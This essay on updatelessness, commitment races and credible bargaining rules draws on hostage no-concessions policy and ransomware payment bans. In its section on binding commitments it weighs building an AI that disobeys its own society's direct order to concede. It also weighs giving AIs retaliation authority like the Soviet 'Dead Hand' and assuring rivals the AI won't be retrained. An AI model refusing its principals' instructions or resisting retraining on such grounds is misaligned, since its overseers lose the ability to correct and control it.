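### Sticking to what looked best beforehand

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned certain information, even after learning it. Suppose a stranger who can reliably predict your choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000 only if she predicts you would have paid her on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying only loses you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

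In Ada's case, the bad news is that Ben has demanded 70 units. An updateless Ada would follow the policy that looked best before she heard from him, rather than just take the remaining 30. If she had thought he was unlikely to demand 70 whatever she did, that policy was to hold out for 50, so she would hold out.

Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so Ada doesn't have to foresee each demand and bind herself against it. But all of these commitments depend on her prior, the probabilities she assigned at the start. If she was in a hurry, her prior may have left out something important.

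### A driver who never swerves

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) is about possibilities that an agent has never thought of, not ones she considers unlikely. For example, someone who doesn't know that a board game has a certain rule can't assign a probability to its coming up. A closed-minded agent sticks to her plan after she discovers such a possibility, which doesn't always make sense, since the newly discovered rule might forbid the move she had planned. An open-minded agent works out what her prior should have been if she had known about the possibility, and switches to the policy that this prior would have favoured.

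They illustrate this with a version of Chicken. Ada is one of the drivers. The other moves first but can perfectly predict how she will respond. She loses nothing if he swerves and she drives on, 1 if she swerves to avoid him, and 10 if they crash.

A normal driver swerves if he predicts Ada would drive on regardless, and drives straight at her if he predicts she would swerve. If every driver is normal, Ada should never swerve, because the other driver will predict this and get out of her way.

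Some drivers may be "crazy", here meaning only that they drive straight no matter what Ada would do. A crazy driver could be irrational, but he could also have predicted her wrongly or committed himself because of an idea of fairness she has never come across. Let *c* be the probability that the other driver is crazy.

- If Ada never swerves, she crashes into the crazy drivers and loses an average of 10*c*.
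- If she swerves whenever someone drives straight at her, both kinds of driver will do so, and she always loses 1.

She should therefore be willing to swerve if *c* is above 10%.

Now suppose Ada has never thought of crazy drivers. She plans never to swerve and expects the other driver to give way, but he comes straight at her. She realises only then that some drivers might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she drives on and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what chance she should have given to crazy drivers at the start. If the answer is 20%, she would have lost 2 on average with a policy of never swerving, so she swerves and loses 1. If the answer is 5%, she would have lost only 0.5 on average, so she drives on, even though she now has every reason to think this driver won't swerve. Someone who simply updated on what she saw would swerve in both cases.

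A normal driver can exploit Ada's open-mindedness. If he predicts that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy drivers, he can drive straight at her to make her think of them. She then loses 1 to him instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that her revised prior favours. They describe a version of open-mindedness that avoids exploitation by keeping the old policy whenever a rival could take advantage of the change. But they prefer the exploitable version, and the example shows why. If 20% of drivers are crazy, an open-minded Ada loses 1 to every driver, instead of nothing to normal drivers and 10 to crazy ones, so her average loss falls from 2 to 1.

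A lot depends on whether Ada should have given crazy drivers a 5% chance or a 20% chance, and there is no agreed method for deciding. One popular proposal is to keep the relative odds of the old possibilities the same when a new one comes up. If she thought Ben was three times as likely to be flexible as stubborn, she would still think so after conceiving of a third type of rival. But this doesn't tell her how likely the third type is, and critics point out that discovering it might also be evidence about the other two. If she treated normal and crazy drivers as equally likely, she would give the crazy ones 50%, which Macé and colleagues offer only as an unrealistic illustration. They think it slightly more realistic for her to consider how her rivals came to be the way they are, including whether evolution might have given some of them a preference for crashing. Reasonable people could do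 this and still disagree about whether the probability is above or below 10%.

Ada could reserve some probability from the start for things she hasn't thought of. This would make her more cautious about extreme policies, but when a particular surprise came, she would still have to decide how likely it should have seemed.

An open-minded agent may sometimes want to become closed-minded, but Macé and colleagues say she would need at least one of three reasons. Revising might take too much computation, it might lead her to beliefs or preferences she doesn't currently endorse, or others might respond better to a fixed policy, perhaps because it is easier to predict.

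### Deferring to a wiser self

Refusing to revise a rule can also leave an agent open to exploitation. In an example DiGiovanni gave in 2025, Alice is worried about conflict, so she commits to accepting any offer above 20%. She hasn't heard of Yudkowsky's policy of accepting unfair offers only some of the time, which she would have chosen if she had known about it. If she is dividing $10 with someone who knows about her commitment, he can offer her $2.01 and keep $7.99. Under Yudkowsky's policy, she would accept this offer just under 63% of the time. He would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so he would do better to offer her $5. If Alice is closed-minded and won't revise her commitment, she loses about $3 because she made it before she knew of the alternative.

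DiGiovanni also described an extension of open-mindedness, crediting the idea to Jesse Clifton. Alice could accept new possibilities and better ways of setting a prior, and also any refinement that a "maximally wise" version of herself would endorse. This would suit a society that plans to debate its values for a century, because it expects to be wiser by the end. It could instruct its AI to bargain as the wiser society would have wanted it to from the start.

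The society would first have to define wisdom. DiGiovanni imagines an AI that commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the beginning. The AI defines this version as one with its current hypotheses, principles for setting priors and picture of what exists. Later, the AI stops believing that rational thought has to start from a prior, but it is still committed to reasoning from one.

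A looser definition would make this less likely, but it would give Ada and Ben more room to disagree about what a wise Ada would want. DiGiovanni asks how complete a definition has to be before it is good enough to lock in, but doesn't claim to know. An agent under pressure from rivals might have to lock in some decisions before it has worked this out.

### Surprises staged on purpose

Kokotajlo objected that open-minded agents could still get into commitment races. If Ada revises her prior whenever she meets something new, Ben can make an outlandish commitment to make her aware that such agents exist. She may then decide that she should have expected them all along, and that the best policy would have been to give in to them. Any agent who foresees this has a reason to make outlandish commitments early.

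Jesse Clifton replied that this was no worse than what would happen if everyone had been fully aware from the start. If Ada had always known about crazy drivers and thought them likely enough, she would have chosen to swerve, and normal drivers would have taken advantage of that too. Kokotajlo didn't see how this differed from ordinary exploitation, since someone who gives in to a threat can also say she would have wanted to give in if she had known from the start that the threat was coming.

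Clifton answered that knowing a threat is coming is different from knowing such threats are possible. Ada revises her prior only because she has learned that they are possible, so rivals have an incentive to tell her only about things she would have wanted to know anyway. Clifton also thought open-mindedness would make agents less afraid to think about their rivals, because they would know they could use a better prior later.

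Kokotajlo accepted that Ben would probably find it harder to change what Ada thinks her prior should have been than to change her current beliefs about him, but asked how much this helped. In our example, it helps quite a lot. Suppose Ada's prior is that 25% of rivals will demand 70 units whatever she does, and the rest will settle for 50 if they predict that she will hold out. Holding out is then her best policy, and she sticks to it when Ben demands 70 because she has already allowed for rivals like him.

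His demand can change her policy only if she had never thought of rivals like him and now decides that she should have expected them to be more than half of all rivals. When she estimates that share, she should leave out rivals who demand 70 only because they expect her to give in, since a policy of holding out would have deterred them.

But people tend to overestimate how predictable something was once it has happened. After seeing Ben's demand, Ada may easily convince herself that stubborn rivals were always likely, and Ben can choose a surprise that encourages this mistake. Clifton's reply works only to the extent that Ada can accurately judge her earlier situation. Even so, Kokotajlo thought it plausible that an open-minded updateless agent would do better than one who simply responds to whatever incentives others have created.

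### Which information to act on

Martín Soto, who had worked on updatelessness with the researcher Abram Demski, argued in 2024 that every piece of information can both help and hurt an agent who uses it. Ada can make better decisions by acting on what she learns, but rivals who predict how she will use it can take advantage of her. She can't escape this tradeoff by learning everything and then choosing what to use, because Ben can influence that choice unless it doesn't depend on what she has learned, in which case she is being updateless.

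Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because she will respond to it as her earlier self would have wanted. This answers the worry that information could hurt her by her earlier self's standards. But Soto also worried that those standards might be poor, since someone who has thought about commitment races for three seconds doesn't know what she might be missing.

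Soto therefore thinks that open-mindedness helps us explore which partial commitments look sensible given what we know now, but doesn't remove the tradeoff. Clifton replied that if Ada knows of a specific way open-mindedness could hurt her, her revised prior might give her reason to stop. If she doesn't know of one, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good.

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski (2024) shows how badly an agent can do if it never learns. Suppose the stranger comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An updateless agent that can afford it keeps paying forever, for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads.

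Demski's other example is an agent whose prior assigns a 50% chance to a world ruled by lizards, who richly reward agents for updating in the ordinary way. The agent actually lives on Earth, but it refuses to pay the stranger because the lizards would have rewarded that policy. Agents need to start with a broad range of possibilities to learn, so their priors will probably include some that are just as strange.

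An undecided agent could have the same problem with its values. In the discussion of the essay, Demski imagined an AI that thinks puppies and rainbows are equally likely to be what matters, and will find out which before it acts. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter and nothing otherwise, while filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter and nothing otherwise. The best policy depends on whether each set of values applies only to the world in which it is correct, or also to what the AI would do in the other possible world.

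| The AI's policy | Average value if each set of values cares about its own world | Average value if each cares about both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |

In the last column, the AI does best, judged by its own prior, if it ignores what it learns and makes rainbows. If Ada were updateless about her values, she might likewise spend a century reflecting on them and then ignore her conclusions. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values. Ada has a strong reason to be, since otherwise there would be little point in leaving her values undecided.

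Demski considers, without necessarily endorsing it as a requirement of rationality, a rule that agents must eventually update on everything they observe. At any time, the agent would act on its prior as updated by its observations up to some earlier date, and this date would keep moving forward. Such an agent would eventually stop paying the stranger. In a negotiation, however, Ben could exploit the rule by waiting. If Ada updates on his demand for 70 only after 20 years, he can get his 70 by going without the resource until then. The delay might deter an impatient rival, but not a patient one.

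Demski's main argument is that we don't yet know what our prior should be. Suppose an AI must choose between two priors that might represent what people believe, and using the wrong one would be catastrophic. If the AI can find out which is correct, we would want it to act on what it finds. People are also still working out which prior to use, so they too should be willing to change it. Clifton pointed out that the original version of open-mindedness already allowed this kind of revision through philosophical reflection.

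Soto replied that we can't tell in general which revisions are safe, because a rival could also punish someone for changing her mind about which beliefs she endorses. Demski was willing to assume this wouldn't happen in order to get clear theoretical results, as long as the theory still gave fairly sensible advice if it did happen.

Demski also hoped that agents could get some of the benefits of both approaches. Suppose you have $500 and the stranger will ask you for $100 five times. You could treat your selves in the heads and tails worlds as two people bargaining under Nash's formula. You should then pay twice and refuse three times, because ending up with $20,500 in one world and $300 in the other gives the largest product. Soto replied that you still have to choose one approach or the other each time you are asked. A mixture therefore helps Ada more if she and Ben bargain repeatedly than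 if they divide the resource only once.

In another comment, Clifton doubted that judging policies by a prior was clearly better than updating in the ordinary way, at least in one of decision theorists' test cases. The case for any form of updatelessness is therefore still unsettled.

### Protecting the process of revision

If Ada used Kokotajlo's test for exploitation, she could revise it through moral and philosophical reasoning, but Kokotajlo suggested that she also apply the test to that reasoning. Suppose Ben's arguments have almost persuaded her that his demand for 70 is fair. Before changing the test to allow it, she would ask whether the change would let Ben exploit her. She should be suspicious if he came up with the arguments only after locking in his demand.

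But a faulty test might prevent its own correction. Suppose Ada's test wrongly counts a housemate's demand that she do half the chores as extortion, and the housemate argues that the test is mistaken. Since the housemate would benefit if Ada agreed, the test may lead her to reject this argument too. Ada could reduce this risk by asking whether the argument would persuade her if it came from someone with nothing to gain. She would still be relying on her present judgement, as she would if she tried to define a maximally wise version of herself.

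Kokotajlo also suggested that agents postpone thinking about their adversaries. Ada would keep learning about other things, including the general theory of cooperation and commitment races, but she wouldn't think in detail about what rivals might commit to until she had adopted a good bargaining strategy. She could learn from historical cultures that let people bind themselves with oaths and took away their status if they broke them. She could also study records of how well different ideas of fairness worked when people from different cultures dealt with each other. Kokotajlo thought things might mostly turn out fine if agents were smart enough to take this kind of precaution before learning too much about each other.

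This suits Ada because she can do most of her thinking about her values without thinking about Ben. But it is hard to avoid thinking about him completely. Soto pointed out that even basic reasoning about a rival's incentives reveals something about what he will do. And Ada can't decide whether to hold out for 50 without some idea of how many rivals will demand 70 regardless. The longer she avoids thinking about strange rivals, the more likely she is to be surprised by one, so she also needs a plan for surprises.

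### Revisions that a rival can't profit from

Soto suggested that because no general rule can separate safe revisions from unsafe ones, researchers should look for kinds of information that seem safe in our particular circumstances. Ada can start by asking whether Ben would gain from causing a given revision.

Ben gains nothing if Ada changes her mind about what to do with her units but still demands the same number. He also has no reason to teach her a policy like Yudkowsky's, which would make unfair offers less profitable for Alice. Such a revision could still cause a clash if Ben has already locked in a demand based on Ada's old policy. Soto thought it would be fairly safe to teach a young AI about safe Pareto improvements if the AI was about to make a naive commitment. Learning about them is safe for Ada as long as the prospect of softer clashes doesn't lead Ben to demand more.

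Ada takes a much bigger risk if she lowers her demand because Ben has done something surprising. If she never did this, she would be like the driver who crashes into every crazy driver she meets, but she can limit how much Ben gains from it. If his demand for 70 convinces her that she should have expected stubborn rivals, she doesn't have to switch from always refusing to always accepting.

She can instead follow Yudkowsky's policy and accept the remaining 30 units with a probability just low enough that Ben gains nothing by staging the surprise. Against a rival who would have demanded 70 regardless, she then gets about 7 units less on average than if she always accepted. She has to adopt this limit before Ben plans his surprise, and he has to know that she won't exceed it.

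## Why would a rival believe that the rule will be kept?

A rule protects Ada only if Ben expects her to keep it. He has to judge whether she can bind herself, whether he can check that she has, and whether she will change the rule as she continues to deliberate. The first two questions arise for every bargainer, but the third is a special problem for an undecided agent. Ben knows that Ada expects to change her mind about her values, so he may expect her to change her mind about her rules too.

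### How sure the rival has to be

The rule can deter Ben even if he isn't certain that Ada will keep it. Suppose Ada has announced that she will demand 50 of the 100 units, and Ben thinks the chance that she will hold out for 50 is *k*. If he demands 50 as well, he gets it. If he demands 70, he gets 10 units when she holds out and 70 when she gives way, which averages 70 − 60*k*. That is worse than 50 if *k* is above one third. A more tempting gamble is to demand 89, the most she would ever concede, which averages 89 − 79*k*. That is worse than 50 if *k* is above about 49%. So the rule deters him if he thinks she is at least as likely to keep it as to drop it.

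Separate doubts can combine to bring Ben's confidence below this threshold. Suppose he is 80% sure that Ada has bound herself, and thinks a binding rule would have a 60% chance of surviving her deliberation. He then gives her only a 48% chance of holding out, and demanding 89 becomes slightly better for him than settling for 50.

A rule of refusing extortion has to be more believable than this. In the earlier example, Ben would stop threatening Ada only if he thought she would refuse at least 80% of the time.

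*A high-level model of AI bargaining* defines a commitment's credibility relative to the agents who need to believe it. Ben might be able to inspect the AI that bargains for Ada, while a smaller rival has to rely on Ada's word about what it will do. The same rule could then deter Ben but not the smaller rival.

### Ways to bind oneself

Schelling's method is to remove one's own options, as the driver in Chicken does by throwing out the steering wheel. Ada could send a representative who has no authority to accept less than 50 units, as long as she can't change the instructions later.

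She could also make giving way worse for herself than holding out. Suppose she deposits 40 of her other units with a third party, who keeps them if she accepts less than 50. If Ben demands 70 and she takes the remaining 30, she forfeits the 40 and ends up 10 units worse off, whereas holding out gains her 10. A deposit of 40 is enough for any demand above 50, because the share left for her is always less than 40 units more than she would get from a clash.

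But the holder of the deposit must refuse to bargain too. Once Ben has locked in 70, holding out leaves Ada with 10 units and the holder with nothing. They would both do better if she paid the holder 5 units to cancel the arrangement and then accepted the 30 that Ben leaves her. If Ben foresees this, the deposit won't deter him.

Reputation binds Ada if giving way now would lose her more in later bargains than it gains her in this one. She can start building a reputation at once, since rivals can see what she accepts without knowing what she values. But reputation helps little if she and Ben bargain only once. Forethought also points out that reputational damage and sanctions don't matter much to a great power that can win a decisive advantage by breaking its word.

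A society can write its rule into law, but the law won't bind anyone who can change it. Absolute rulers, for example, have trouble borrowing cheaply because lenders know that the ruler can cancel the debt. Rodrik and Zeckhauser describe the general problem in *The Dilemma of Government Responsiveness*. A government may be unable to stop future governments from responding to events. They might bail out a dictator to avoid a bloodbath, for example, and anyone who expects such a response has less reason to behave well. The remedies they propose include contracts, constitutional provisions, reputation and arrangements that give governments more to lose by responding.

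A society that is undecided about its values could require two votes, held several years apart and each won by a large majority, to repeal its bargaining rule. It could leave the debate about values to ordinary politics. This would protect the rule from a sudden panic, but not from a lasting change of opinion.

AI may offer stronger ways to commit to a rule. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions auditable instructions, carefully trained successors, and software built around an AI to keep its ordinary demands separate from its rules for renegotiating. Developers already publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and they train the models to follow them. Ben can read such a document, but he can't tell from it what the model will do when he demands 70 units.

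Training can give an AI a bargaining disposition, as it did in the models that learned to treat surrogate threats like real ones. The experiment on Kimi K2.6 suggests that training can also disturb such a disposition. Ben therefore needs some assurance that Ada won't retrain or replace her AI after he has made his demand.

Committing to the rule is awkward for a society that wants its AI to defer to it, because Ben can try to frighten the society into ordering the AI to accept 30 units. For Ben to believe that the AI will keep the rule, the AI would have to disobey that order while still obeying the society about what the units are for. Keeping this exception to obedience narrow limits the damage if the rule is mistaken, but the society would still be building an AI that refuses a direct instruction.

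### Letting the rival check

Forethought considers how great powers might use AI to make agreements binding. Each could give an AI system the authority to retaliate if the other broke the deal, even when retaliating no longer served a purpose. Forethought compares this to "Dead Hand", a Soviet system designed to launch a nuclear counterattack even if the country's leaders were dead. An AI could be less crude, matching its response to the size of the breach.

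Each power could also install a system that would damage its own side if it broke the deal. Ada could likewise build a machine that destroys 40 of her other units if she ever accepts less than 50. The machine would work like the deposit, except that she would have no holder to bribe.

The machine helps only if Ben can tell what it does. Forethought acknowledges that one side may struggle to verify that the other's system would enforce the terms. Ben could test a copy with thousands of different demands, but he would have to know that the copy matched the machine in charge and didn't recognise the tests. Ada takes a risk by giving him a copy, since he could use it to search for demands that the machine handles badly.

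Ben could instead try to understand the AI's internal workings with interpretability tools, which *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists among the means AIs might develop for verifying commitments. Researchers already use such tools to study parts of a model, but Ben needs good evidence of how the whole system will respond to a demand it may not face for years, which is much harder to get. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues don't provide that evidence, because the agents had no way to break their promises.

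Ada and Ben could avoid inspecting each other's machines by building one together. Forethought imagines the United States and China creating an impartial military force, controlled by AI systems that enforce their deal. In the past, a force strong enough to enforce such a deal would have been too dangerous, because everyone would have tried to capture or influence it. Forethought suggests that jointly designed AIs could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The two countries could also make themselves depend on each other by merging some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency.

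A shared enforcer is more useful for upholding a deal than for reaching it. Ben has no reason to help build a machine that enforces Ada's demand for 50 unless he has already decided to accept it. So Ada needs another way to make her rule believable while they bargain, though the enforcer could protect her share afterwards.

None of these AI enforcers exists yet, but states have already used methods from arms control. Two powers could agree to grow in proportion, with each ready to retaliate if the other grew too fast. Forethought says this works only if each can observe the other's strength, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons relied on satellites and on-site inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides would remain vulnerable to retaliation.

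A power might still secretly gather the technology it needs to break away. Forethought also warns that leaders may find the most promising AI mechanisms too strange or untested to trust. It is fairly unsure whether such a high-stakes deal could be enforced, but more hopeful than not.

### Whether deliberation will undo the rule

Even if Ben can see that Ada has bound herself to the rule, he may doubt that the commitment will last. A society that debates its values for a century will have new leaders and new citizens by the end, and most of them won't have chosen the rule. Ben can try to persuade them to drop it, or wait for them to drop it on their own.

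Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the society will repeal its rule, after which Ben could get 70 units instead of the 50 he could have today. The rule has only about a 37% chance of lasting 100 years. If Ben is willing to wait indefinitely, he does better by waiting as long as each year's delay lowers the units' value to him by less than about 0.4%. If the annual chance of repeal is 5%, he will wait even if each year's delay lowers their value by nearly 2%. A rival who plans to use distant space for billions of years might easily be that patient.

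The society could discourage a rival from delaying by reducing its offer each year that he waits, but it would have to make this part of the rule equally hard to repeal. It could also adopt the rule for a shorter period. If the risk of the rule ending early is 1% a year, a 20-year rule has about an 82% chance of lasting the full 20 years. But a patient rival would then wait for the term to end.

The best reply to Ben's doubt is that Ada is much more likely to repeal some rules than others after reflection. Suppose she thinks she will end up with one of four moral views, with chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A rule of demanding half the units suits all of them except the 10% view, which holds that she should accept almost anything to avoid a clash. A rule of never trading away an untouched planet suits only the 40% view. If she will repeal any rule that doesn't suit her final view, she has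 a 90% chance of keeping the rule about units but only a 40% chance of keeping the rule about planets. Ben needs to be only about 49% sure that she will hold out for 50, so the rule about units can work even if he has some doubt about whether she has bound herself.

Ada can show Ben this reasoning without telling him which view she will adopt, since she only has to list the views she takes seriously and explain how each would judge the rule. He can check her explanations, but it is harder for him to check that the list is complete, or that 10% is a reasonable figure for the view that would undo the rule. The four views might also depend on a shared assumption. If Ada came to accept a decision theory that gave her no reason to keep old commitments, she might drop the rule whichever moral view she held.

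A more serious difficulty is that the same views may also agree that Ada should give in. Before Ben makes a demand, three of the four favour a rule that will get her 50 units. But once he has locked in 70, any view on which only what happens next matters, and more units are better than fewer, ranks giving in, which gets her 30 units, above refusing, which gets her 10. Broad support makes her less likely to repeal the rule after calm reflection, but doesn't stop her from breaking it under pressure. She still needs a deposit, a machine or some other way to bind herself, unless she is updateless and Ben can tell.

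Rodrik and Zeckhauser suggest that governments can remain responsive without spoiling other people's incentives if they act on variables that those people don't control. Ada could likewise let her rule lapse in circumstances that Ben can't bring about.

### Refusing to pay for hostages

The long record of governments that refuse to pay ransom shows what happens when an agent announces a rule against giving in. According to *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the research organisation RAND, the American policy began almost by accident. President Nixon's answer to a question about one case became the general rule. In March 1973, the group Black September seized two American diplomats in Sudan and demanded the release of prisoners, including Robert Kennedy's assassin. Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not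 give in to blackmail. Hours later, the kidnappers murdered both Americans and a Belgian official.

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself to such a policy. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe the model. The government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects the chance that an attempted kidnapping fails. The kidnappers then attack if they expect to gain overall. A pledge never to negotiate is sure to stop them only under demanding conditions:

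- The kidnappers believe the pledge.
- The government knows in advance what refusing will cost it.
- The kidnappers gain only if they win concessions.
- The government spends enough on security to prevent successful kidnappings.

Sandler and Arce regard all of these as doubtful in practice. The pledge is "time inconsistent", meaning that a government can have good reason to make it and good reason to break it later. Suppose a government expects to lose 10 by refusing a ransom in a typical case and 20 by paying, because paying encourages more kidnappings. It therefore pledges to refuse. If kidnappers then capture somebody whose death would mean a loss of 50, it does better to pay. Sandler and Arce conclude that removing this temptation requires limiting the government's discretion, for example through a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for giving in.

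Ada's position is worse than the government's in one respect. The government is unsure whom the kidnappers will capture, but it has some idea of how much it cares about its citizens. Ada may discover during her century of debate that something she left unprotected matters enormously to her. If Ben controls it by then, she will have a strong reason to break her pledge, and he can foresee this.

The United States broke its pledge. President Reagan declared in 1985 that America would never make concessions to terrorists, according to War on the Rocks. In 1985 and 1986, his administration secretly sold arms to Iran, expecting Iran to use its influence over the groups holding Americans in Lebanon. Sandler and Arce name three hostages whose release the administration obtained. Jenkins notes that the kidnappers seized more people during this period, which gave them more hostages to trade. Israel,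 which had taken a similar stance, was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974.

Yet the American policy survived both these events and changes in what officials wanted from it. Jenkins explains that the policy at first kept the United States out of direct negotiations and made host governments responsible for protecting diplomats. Officials later defended it mainly as a deterrent, and more recently as a way to deny terrorists money. The policy's history gives some support to the idea that a rule is safer from repeal if it serves several possible aims. It also shows that a government can keep a rule as official policy while secretly breaking it.

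### Whether the refusals deterred kidnappers

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, studied whether concessions led to more kidnappings. They compared three groups of countries, using a statistical model to find when the usual rate of kidnappings changed. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won concessions in each group.

| Whose citizens the kidnappers held | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
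|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries known for conceding | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues treated the United States and the United Kingdom as one group. They estimated that kidnappers' successes encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group. For the whole of 1978–2013, the estimates were between 26% and 57%. They concluded that Americans and Britons would have suffered more kidnappings if their governments had been readier to concede.

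The figures also suggest why kidnappers might not have believed the American pledge. Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions more often when they held Americans than when they held citizens of the ten countries known for conceding. Other governments made some of these concessions, but that makes no difference to a kidnapper who wants his comrades released from prison.

Two other studies found no sign that kidnappers avoid citizens of countries that refuse to pay. A 2015 study for West Point by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton found that jihadist groups mostly seized whoever was available. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counts 225 American hostages since 2001, compared with 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons, and finds no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken.

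Raw totals can't show that refusing has no effect, because they don't account for how many Americans travel to dangerous places or how much the kidnappers hate the United States. Brandt and colleagues avoid part of this problem by studying changes over time. But their result could partly reflect where kidnappers were active, since al-Qaeda's affiliates operated in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier targets. Jenkins calls their findings robust but says other possible influences need a much closer look. He thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, though he admits he is "on soft ground".

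There is much less doubt that hostages suffer when governments refuse concessions. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 32% of their British ones, compared with 12% of other Western hostages. Hostility to the two countries may explain part of the gap. Jenkins also cites New America's finding that more hostages died after France began moving towards a policy of no concessions in 2010. Refusing may do the most harm when the policy is new, because rivals who expect the old policy are still making threats. Ada therefore has a reason to adopt her rule before Ben forms any expectations about her.

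### Rivals who don't know, believe or care

According to Jenkins, a sincere refusal might fail to deter kidnappers because they may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care.

The data Jenkins reviews include 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 and probably didn't understand the policy. Unknown kidnappers carried out another 118. Jenkins thinks they were mostly criminals who wanted money and didn't mind whether the government or the victim's family paid. Other kidnappers wanted publicity, a shield against bombing or an excuse to kill someone, which they could get without any concession.

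The American policy was also hard for outsiders to follow. The government refused to pay terrorists, but it exchanged prisoners of war, let families and companies pay, and allowed other governments to make concessions. Americans could explain each exception by its history, but a kidnapper might see only inconsistency. When President Obama confirmed in 2015 that the government wouldn't prosecute families for paying, some newspapers reported a change of policy, although no family had ever been prosecuted for it.

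Partial refusals can also shift the danger to someone else. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Brazil's government instead freed 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. But kidnappings eventually declined in Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay despite their different policies. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the destruction of the groups responsible, often by brutal means.

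Some of this applies directly to Ada. If she refuses Ben's demands but her allies pay him whenever he threatens her, he will keep threatening her. She has to bind her allies as well, or choose a rule that still works if they pay. Other parts of the record fit her case less well. A capable AI that studies her carefully is more likely to know about her rule than a remote tribal group was to know about American policy. She is also unlikely to be able to catch and punish Ben, which seems to have been the most effective deterrent to kidnapping.

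### Banning ransomware payments

Criminals use ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data, to demand payment from victims. Some governments have tried to deter attacks by banning certain victims from paying. These bans come closer to Schelling's idea than Nixon's pledge did, because they take the decision away from the person under pressure.

In April 2022, North Carolina became the first American state to ban ransom payments by state agencies and local governments. The law also forbids them to communicate with the attackers, according to the law firm BakerHostetler. A state official quoted in The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* said that the law takes the decision about paying "off the table". Florida's ban took effect that July, according to Hunton's *Florida Enacts Law Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Cyber Ransoms*. StateScoop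 reports that North Carolina's ban covers schools and the state university, while Florida's excludes educational institutions. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Dear Mary* (2024) notes that Tennessee also restricts payments by public bodies, and that American law generally lets private companies pay.

New York has made paying a ransom more burdensome for the financial companies it regulates. They must report a payment within 24 hours and justify it within 30 days, according to Dow Jones Risk Journal's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026).

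On 3 December 2026, the British government announced that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) lists hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs among those covered. The government plans to include the ban in its National Security Bill, so it is not yet law. Medium and large organisations will also have to report attacks within 72 hours.

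Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, points out that the announcement didn't mention an earlier plan to make victims not covered by the ban notify officials before paying. These victims will only have to disclose payments afterwards. For security reasons, the government also won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators that the ban covers. Its spokesperson didn't respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay.

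The security researcher Jamie MacColl, quoted in RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers' ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), doubts that a partial ban will deter many criminals, because most of them attack whoever they can. He thinks they would probably take notice only of a complete ban.

Evidence about the American bans is weak. The Ransomware Task Force, a group backed by the White House, says that attacks haven't fallen in Florida or North Carolina. The threat analyst Brett Callow replied in Cybersecurity Dive that criminals in Russia may not know that a state has a ban, or even which state a victim is in, but that they would notice a national ban. If attackers don't know which victims a law binds, it may fail to deter them even if it binds those victims very well. Attacks might also have risen faster without the bans.

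Ada could easily make the same mistake by promising to resist any threat to what she values. The British government knows which organisations its ban covers but won't publish the full list. Ada can't publish a list at all, because she hasn't decided what belongs on it. Ben might then threaten something in the hope that her rule doesn't cover it. If she instead promises to reject any deal that leaves her with fewer than 50 units, he can tell from the size of his demand whether her rule covers it.
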